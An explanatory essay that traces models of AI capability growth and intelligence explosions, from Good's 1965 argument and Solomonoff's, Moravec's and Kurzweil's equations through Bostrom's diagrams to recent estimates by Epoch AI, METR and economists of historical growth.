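# How arguments about AI capability growth moved from illustrative curves to estimated models

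## What separates an illustrative curve from an estimated model?

Models of AI capability growth describe how fast AI systems may improve once they take part in the research that improves them. All of them start from a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers produce better AI, which then helps more. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a capable enough machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" in this way, and people have since represented the loop in drawings, equations, simulations and statistical fits. The disagreement is about how strong the feedback is, since hardly anyone disputes that some exists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a one-unit gain in the capability of today's models adds to the capability of the next generation. If it adds little, research speeds up somewhat and the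 effect dies away, but if it adds a lot, years of progress could fit into months.

An upward-bending curve may be a drawing, the solution of an equation, the output of a simulation or a fit to measurements. Readers cannot tell which from the shape alone, but the four deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Four kinds of model

An illustrative curve conveys an idea through its shape. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses one in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) to explain what better software does. He draws a sloping line that relates capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. He then slides the line to the left to show that, after a software improvement, a model reaches the same capability with less compute. The drawing needs no data because its purpose is to introduce effective compute, which is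 physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with ten times the compute and software three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. But the drawing relies on the assumption that the line slides without tilting, and Ho goes on to discuss experiments in which it does tilt, so a reader who took the drawing for a finding would be misled.

A toy equation replaces the drawn curve with a rule, so that others can work out the consequences. The economist Charles Jones does this near the start of *Growth and Ideas* (2004), with what he calls a "toy economy". It has workers but no machines or schooling, and a fixed share of the workers look for new ideas while the rest make goods. From this he derives that long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth. The result follows exactly from his assumptions, but algebra cannot establish that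 a real economy finds ideas by the rule he wrote down.

Calibration puts numbers into the equations. The modeller takes each parameter from a published study, a company's figures or plain judgement, and computes the result, by simulation if there are many equations. A small example, with a single formula, is the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues themselves call "very rough". In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

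- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the gain in research effort from a more capable model;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the gain in capability at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. With these values, the loop needs each extra point on the index to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Productivity gains reported by engineers at the AI company Anthropic imply about 9 per cent, so the loop falls short, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is probably too high.

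Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure in the formula and leaving the other inputs unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent exceeds it. The conclusion therefore depends on which study the modeller picks. This doesn't prove that the loop is already strong enough, because the other inputs are just as uncertain.

To estimate a model, the analyst infers the parameter from measurements of inputs and outputs, along with the range of values consistent with the data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of doing this for research. The crudest divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Linear regression fits an approximate version of the research equation in logarithms. Maximum likelihood treats progress as partly random and finds the parameter values that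 make the observed record most probable. Bayesian inference adds a prior judgement about plausible values, which helps when data are scarce.

One case Erdil and colleagues study is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that has needed less and less computing for a given strength of play since 2013. The output is fairly easy to chart. It drifts upward with small fluctuations and jumps in 2020, when the developers brought in neural networks. Research input is harder to measure, because one could count only the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, so the estimate depends on which count is used. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than a model in which research effort has no effect.

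An estimate does not have to be precise. Ho of Epoch AI collected published estimates of yearly software progress that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and he puts an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold around his own best guess. An estimate still has an advantage over an illustrative curve, because readers can see how wide the range is and new data can narrow it or show it to be wrong.

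Many forecasts mix these kinds, combining measured trends with judgements. One example is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It moved the median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years from the group's model of eight months earlier, mainly because the group had changed how it represented the automation of research. An error bar around any single parameter does not cover such a change. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends modelling on the grounds that the alternative is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. This argument has some merit, because the critic could find errors in the earlier model only once the group had published it, and nobody can check a forecast that stays in someone's head.

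### The research equation

Many of the models contain the same equation, which comes from the economics of growth. In the early 1990s a popular family of growth models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that the philosopher Toby Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), its central equation is

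dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the capability a system gets from a unit of computing. dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of a researcher, which sets the overall scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. It is normally below 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and chase the same ideas. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number speeds up progress by only about 41 per cent.

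The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If β is positive, this rate falls as technology advances, unless research labour grows enough to make up for it. When β is between 0 and 1, researchers can still produce more in absolute terms as knowledge accumulates, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but they add a shrinking percentage to what already exists. Jones writes φ where the equation above has 1−β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for the pattern across many industries and levels of detail, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

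Economists call exponents of this kind elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed, so one per cent more research labour raises the speed of progress by λ per cent. Because elasticities have no units, modellers can take them from farming or semiconductors and apply them to AI, though doing so may not be justified.

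To bring in the feedback loop, one lets AI do the research. Ord describes the usual step: research labour becomes the computing devoted to research multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A now appears twice on the right-hand side, and its exponent rises from 1−β to 1+λ−β. With computing fixed, growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. (Ord himself uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β.)

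### Decelerating, exponential and accelerating growth

Doubling times make the possible outcomes easier to picture. Suppose a measure of capability takes one year to double. Each later doubling might take 10 per cent longer than the one before, the same time, or 10 per cent less. In the research equation with a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, so β is about 0.14 in the first case, 0 in the second and −0.15 in the third. If AI supplies the labour, β−λ replaces β.

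| Each doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for five doublings | Level after 2 years | Level after 5 years | Level after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 2.1 years | 6.1 years | 3.8 | 19 | 106 |
| the same time | 2.0 years | 5.0 years | 4.0 | 32 | 512 |
| 10% less time | 1.9 years | 4.1 years | 4.3 | 96 | 3.8 million |

(The starting level is 1.)

When the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential. When it lengthens, the percentage growth rate falls, though the level keeps rising. When it shortens, growth is superexponential. In this example, the doubling times of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never add up to more than 10 years, however many are included, so the path passes every finite level within 10 years. This is called a finite-time singularity, and not all superexponential growth has one. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity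 to go to infinity. On the usual reading, the curve may describe part of the path well, but some limit that the equation leaves out takes over before the singularity.

After two years, the highest path in the table is only about 15 per cent above the lowest. Probably no one could detect a gap that small in AI progress. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, warns that, on its best-known measure, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. A forecaster with two doublings of data could honestly draw any of the three curves, but by the ninth year the forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

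Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. It measures the difficulty of the tasks in human working time, not how long the AI runs. It also depends heavily on the kind of task, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen.

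Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That record spans roughly ten doublings. In the example above, ten doublings take about 16, 10 and 6.5 years, so a record of this length is enough to distinguish a steady exponential from growth whose pace changes throughout. It is much less useful for detecting a change that began in 2024, because it includes only a few doublings from then on. Similarly, METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of where it levels off.

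### Competing definitions

Authors also disagree about what to call these outcomes. METR sorted uses of "recursive self-improvement" in July 2026 and found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic on both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. Ord applies the term even to cases where humans do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out.

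"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham also quotes, use "software intelligence explosion" to mean several years of AI progress happening in one year through software advances alone. If AI made five years' worth of progress in twelve months on fixed hardware and then stalled, that would be an explosion only under Ho and Whitfill's definition. Two people who expect the same events could therefore disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

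Here, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, whether or not the underlying equation has a singularity. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and software alone, with computing hardware fixed. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves, even when outside inputs such as people and hardware stay the same. "Recursive self-improvement" appears only where an author uses it, in that author's sense.

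## What did the early diagrams and equations claim?

Equations for the intelligence explosion came before its two best-known diagrams. Good made the argument in prose in 1965. A computer scientist published differential equations for it in 1985, but nobody had measured most of the numbers in them. The diagrams followed in 2014 and 2015.

### Good's argument

Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fits the whole argument into three sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

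1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

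Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but the one on the reading site Bookmate includes it.

The definition implies that the machine designs better than any human, but not that it can design something better than itself. Even if it can improve on itself once, an explosion needs many rounds of improvement, with gains that don't shrink too quickly and rounds that don't take too long. Good gave no figure for either. He also assumed more than he needed to. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI could be very good at building AI while remaining poor at other things, such as charming people, so the loop might begin well before a machine surpasses humans at everything.

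The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made the claim about pace more explicit, writing that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that such minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Sandberg (2009) notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Vinge offered no quantitative model, and his description fits two very different patterns of growth. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many happen within two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened.

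### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, had already written down a rule for the pace. In Ord's simplified version, computing speeds double at regular intervals because researchers work on them. If the researchers are themselves programs, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, and the whole series takes 4 years.

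Solomonoff did not use this series himself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and reasoned that it would halve in two once as many artificial researchers as human ones were at work. He then let money buy the artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending, so as computing gets cheaper, the same budget adds researchers faster. By the second equation, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4), which reproduces the four-year halving when c stays at 1. Together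 the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term represents a feedback loop in which researchers make computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more researchers. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite time. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years if one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices (R = 1). With a tenth of the budget it was 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so a hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the time less than fivefold. An exact solution shortens each time by about a tenth of a year.

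Solomonoff needed prices to turn this into a forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Together they would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, but only 100 million forty years later because of falling prices. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" about eleven years later, in the mid-2030s. Solomonoff considered infinity "a bit high" and instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

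The singularity comes from Solomonoff's second equation, not from the four-year halving, which was an observed trend, or the price of a brain, which was a guess. In the terms of the research equation, the second equation sets λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. These assumptions are stronger than necessary, because the equation still produces a singularity whenever λ is larger than β, the same condition that governs a software loop on fixed hardware. So his conclusion may be right even though his parameters are surely too generous. He had no data to settle the question, and he admitted to "a faith based on performance of the past" in the technologies that would have to keep prices falling.

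### How little it takes to get a singularity

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how strong the feedback has to be. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). Under this assumption, computer speed grows exponentially when humans add knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity when computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed.

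He thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect, so he tried weaker ones. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is only exponential. But with V = W², the singularity returns, which surprised him. He got the square from the fairly modest-sounding assumption that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

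Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the question to a single quantity x and looked for the boundary. He scaled away every constant, so his solutions have no units or dates. The table below adds a unit of time by assuming that x starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in two years.

| Growth rule (dx/dt) | Level after 2 years | Singularity |
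|---|---|---|
| x | 2.0 | none |
| x to the power 1.01 | 2.0 | after 289 years |
| x to the power 1.1 | 2.1 | after 29 years |
| x² | 3.3 | after 2.9 years |
| x(1 + log x) | 2.7 | none |
| x(1 + log x)² | 9.6 | after 2.9 years |

Any exponent even slightly above 1 gives a singularity, but it may be centuries away. The rule x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. This curve never reaches infinity, but it is far above the curve with exponent 1.1 for nearly all of the 29 years. We can therefore infer very little about the next decade from whether an equation has a singularity.

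The programmer Hal Finney soon objected, in a 1999 mailing-list thread titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Someone replied that a more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. That second complaint was fair, since growth economists already had equations of this kind and better ways of thinking about their parameters. But economists sometimes excluded explosive growth by assumption. Sandberg cites a 2007 paper in which Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen counted a path of knowledge as plausible only if it never became infinite in finite time, which left them with exponential growth. He objects that a singularity is no reason to discard an equation, since theories of gravity have singularities too.

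### Kurzweil's fitted curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought in data. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculating machines and computers from the whole twentieth century. The horizontal axis was the year and the vertical axis was calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points bent upward. By his reading, computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He matched them with the formula

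calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent 3.4^(…) makes this a double exponential. It implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.65 years in 2050. Kurzweil used it to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

This is a fitted curve with units on both axes, not a sketch or a toy equation. Kurzweil's explanation for it is weaker than the fit. He first assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that computing adds to knowledge, which yields only a plain exponential. To get the upward bend, he added spending on computing that grows exponentially, independently of the model's other variables. The solution he printed in 2001 still isn't a double exponential, because its growth rate rises only linearly. *The Law of Accelerating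 Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives one.

The slip greatly affects the forecast. A curve of the 2001 kind that matches the fitted formula in 1900, 1950 and 2000 stays within a factor of about 1.5 of it throughout the century, but is about 4,000 times lower by 2050. It would be hard to tell the two apart even with good measurements of 49 machines, so the forecast for 2050 depends on which form Kurzweil preferred. He rejected stronger forms, those with a singularity, on similar grounds, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Sandberg questions why spending should grow at its own fixed pace when more knowledge would presumably make the economy richer. If knowledge fed back into spending at all, Kurzweil's equations would have a singularity too.

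Historical turning points are worse data than computer prices, because authors choose which events count. Sandberg reports that Theodore Modis collected such turning points and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same collection and concluded that the pace of change was doubling every decade.

A deeper difficulty is that human engineers built every machine in Kurzweil's data, so the trend cannot show what happens once AI does the engineering. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a 1,000-dollar computer was a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replies in the paper with what he calls an equally naive extrapolation. If human engineers double computing speed in 18 months, engineers running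 on those computers would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure either. The sum also assumes that the engineers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they benefited from every small improvement immediately, the total would be about 26 months. Ord later proved that, when feedback comes in discrete rounds, a singularity is possible only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough. Yudkowsky's own conclusion is weaker and harder to deny. If a trend was measured against calendar time while engineers worked at a constant speed, progress should rise above that trend if the engineers speed up.

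### How much does each generation gain?

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI somewhat above the human level would lead to AI far above it. His argument rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, quoted by Cunningham, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". So if a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. The thesis supplies the premise missing from Good's argument, but it doesn't specify how long each generation of machines takes.

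In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad objects that Chalmers needs the proportion to hold over many generations, and that there is good reason to expect it to fall because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, progress stalls on whichever component is slowest to improve, and physical resources run short. Cleverer designers may well have built cleverer systems so far, but this supports proportional gains only over the range people have seen, which is a small part of the range Chalmers's conclusion covers.

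How much this weakens the argument depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is half the last (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, so there is no explosion. If the gains shrink more slowly, with each equal to 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent), intelligence grows without limit but takes about 600 generations to double. With a constant gain of 10 per cent, it doubles in about seven.

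 Neither philosopher measured how fast the gains shrink in AI research, so the dispute stayed open.

Yudkowsky had debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and his 2013 paper frames it as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment," meaning what an AI gains when it uses its thinking to develop better hardware or better algorithms for thinking. He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces by causing fissions. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

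An AI might have a k below 1 if its performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. Such an AI would gain about 6.908 units of ability from 1,000 units of work, and reinvesting that ability would raise the gain only to about 6.915, where it would stay. A k slightly above 1 resembles the world economy, which reinvests its output and grows steadily. Yudkowsky defends a k well above 1, largely because human evolution did not seem to need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence, and because people have never been able to use their discoveries to build better brains.

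The reactor also shows why k alone does not determine how fast the reaction grows. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky also collected evidence, which was mixed. Exponentially more computing gives a chess program only a steady rise in rating. But thanks to better software, a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points higher than the champion machine Deep Blue while using roughly a fifth of the computing. Intel had to invest exponentially more in research to keep chips improving exponentially. Yudkowsky warned against choosing one of these curves as the model for AI. He proposed that each side write its position as a function from investment to output and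 state which historical facts would refute it. This proposal is close to a plan for estimation, but the paper does not carry it out.

### Bostrom's formula and two diagrams

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into one line in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth leads to a singularity. In the research equation with λ = 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, the border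 between slowing and accelerating growth.

The formula helps organise the disagreement, but it can't be used to predict anything without an assumption about how recalcitrance behaves. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds the evidence ambiguous. Costs in many industries fall exponentially, which looks like low recalcitrance, but their production also grows exponentially, so the progress may just reflect more effort. In other work, returns diminish as effort accumulates.

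Bostrom's takeoff figure plots "system capability" against time. The curve starts low, climbs steeply and levels off, crossing horizontal lines for a human baseline, the combined ability of civilisation and strong superintelligence. Two spans on the time axis mark the wait until takeoff and the duration of takeoff. Neither axis has units or numbers. The formula should determine the curve's slope, but Bostrom assigns no values to its terms, so the figure could depict any of the takeoff speeds he distinguishes, from minutes or days to decades or centuries.

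Tim Urban's drawings, published in 2015 in the essay *The AI Revolution* on his blog *Wait But Why*, reached a much wider public. In one of them, a stick figure stands on a graph of "human progress" against time, where a nearly flat line turns almost straight up. Here, too, the axes have no units, and Urban chose the slope himself. The text relies on Kurzweil's claims about accelerating progress, but an exponential curve has no special point where it turns upward. If a quantity doubles every year and one plots any ten years of it to fill a frame, the line stays in the bottom tenth for more than six years and then rises steeply. The plot looks the same whichever ten years one picks, so people at any point on an exponential curve could draw themselves at the corner.

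Another of Urban's drawings puts an ant, a bird, a chimp, a "dumb human" and Einstein on a vertical axis of intelligence. The line for AI passes the two humans almost at once because their marks are close together. The line needn't accelerate to do this, so the drawing gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Sandberg makes the point about spacing with a formal version of a similar sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate. If the human range is 2 per cent of the distance from zero to Einstein, a machine that takes fifty years to reach the bottom of that range crosses it in about one more year.

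Without a unit, even the shape of such a curve is arbitrary. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The equations avoided this problem by modelling something countable, such as computing per dollar or the number of researchers, but they left out what Good had described. In Solomonoff's loop, researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. This helps to explain why Sandberg, after surveying Solomonoff's model and many others, still reported a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion.

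### When, and how fast

The sketches were most useful for separating when takeoff would begin from how fast it would go, two questions that people tended to conflate. Bostrom's figure shows that takeoff could be far off and still be abrupt, or begin soon and take decades. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had also treated the questions separately, and they require different evidence. Hardware trends are relevant to the date. Moravec (1998) extrapolated them in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and predicted that cheap machines with enough power would arrive in the 2020s. The speed depends on how much progress research effort yields, which hardware price trends don't show. Yudkowsky thought the date was probably unknowable but hoped for progress on understanding the returns to research.

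Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, a page in Boys Who Cried AI's online collection of AI predictions, lists this forecast as incorrect. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't test his argument about what such a machine would do.

In a postscript, Solomonoff conceded that the price he had assumed for brain-equivalent hardware might be 3 to 10 times too low. With prices halving every four years, that error alone would delay the start of his feedback loop by 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had overestimated how much hardware was needed, which would make the start earlier. The loop would still take eleven years to run. To revise that figure, he would have had to know how much faster computing improves when more researchers work on it.

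## Does the history of economic growth point to an explosion?

Solomonoff had no measurement of how much faster technology improves when more people work on it. History provides a rough one, because population and technology have grown together for thousands of years. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were presumably joking about the day, but the curve fitted well. Later researchers tried to explain why and to find out whether economic output follows the same pattern.

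### People and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived such a curve from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so better technology ends up supporting more people, not richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, technology improves faster in a larger population. In symbols,

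p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

(dA/dt)/A = g p

Here p is population, A is technology, ȳ is the fixed income level, g is research productivity per person, and α, which is below 1, is the exponent on labour in production. By the first equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Substituting the second gives

(dp/dt)/p = g p/(1−α)

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate and halves the time to the next doubling. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

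Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. In his main regression, each extra billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth, and the constant term is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory requires. Applied to the 3 billion people alive in 1960, this rule gives an infinite population in about 2023. Kremer did not expect this to happen, because in the fuller version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow. Incomes then rise, and richer people have fewer children.

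Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their technological ranking matched their order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as the quality of their land. Kremer's model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, he needed feedback about six times as strong as in his regression, and even then the model predicted only about a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

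The regression has a similar weakness. It accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation comes from the last two centuries. At the fitted rate, the population would have taken about 47,000 years to grow from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, but it took 10,000. It would then have taken about 770 years to reach the 545 million of 1600, but it took 1,600. The researcher Ben Garfinkel also tested the claim that growth is proportional to size, and rejected it. His result doesn't rule out a weaker claim, because growth that rises less than proportionally with size still accelerates and, in the equation, still reaches infinity.

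The result is also hard to apply to AI because population history alone cannot separate λ, the effect of more researchers, from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Kremer separated them by adding modern growth rates of 2 per cent a year for technology and 1 per cent for population. This gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r = 2, but it counts the whole population as researchers. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort directly and, with λ set to 1, put β at about 3 for the American economy, which makes r about a third. The two values of r are on opposite sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

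### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Growth may instead have sped up in jumps. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) extends DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output back to two million BC and describes the record as a sequence of "modes", each with a constant doubling time: about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Output has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, this is because the shift from farming to industry is very gradual and reaches its midpoint only in 2020.

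The farming and industrial economies each grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the economy before. Hanson found a similar ratio between the growth rate of the hunting economy and the earlier growth rate of animal brains. If the next jump is the same size, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's forecast depends heavily on how he joined the modes together. He also tried adding four exponentials, which fitted almost as well with the same number of free parameters (an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 for his first version). The jumps in the summed version imply a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. He preferred the first version, but when he refitted both to data ending in 1900, the summed version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the first version predicted 22-fold.

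Hanson used rounder numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum. He took the present doubling time of output as 15 years, expected growth to speed up 60 to 250 times, and concluded that output would double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause, because no improvement to one small sector could have so large an effect, while wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

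Hanson compared his growth modes with a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the modes, since they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either model allows for faster growth in future. A smooth curve gives a date for the explosion, but if growth comes in jumps, one has to guess the timing and size of the next jump from two or three earlier cases.

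### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gave the smooth curve a much more careful test. Roodman, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a series for gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It starts in 10,000 BC at 1.6 billion dollars a year, or 4 million people times 400 dollars each in 1990 prices, and ends in 2019 at 73.6 trillion. Informally, his model is

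growth rate = s y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s reflects how much people reinvest and how productively, and δ allows for depreciation. B is the scale effect. If it is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks, and if it is positive, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. It plays the same part as λ−β in the software loop.

Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock such as a plague or an early invention has lasting effects because it changes the size of the economy from which it then grows. He adapted mathematics from the pricing of financial assets to calculate how probable each observation was given the previous one, then chose the parameters that made the whole record most probable.

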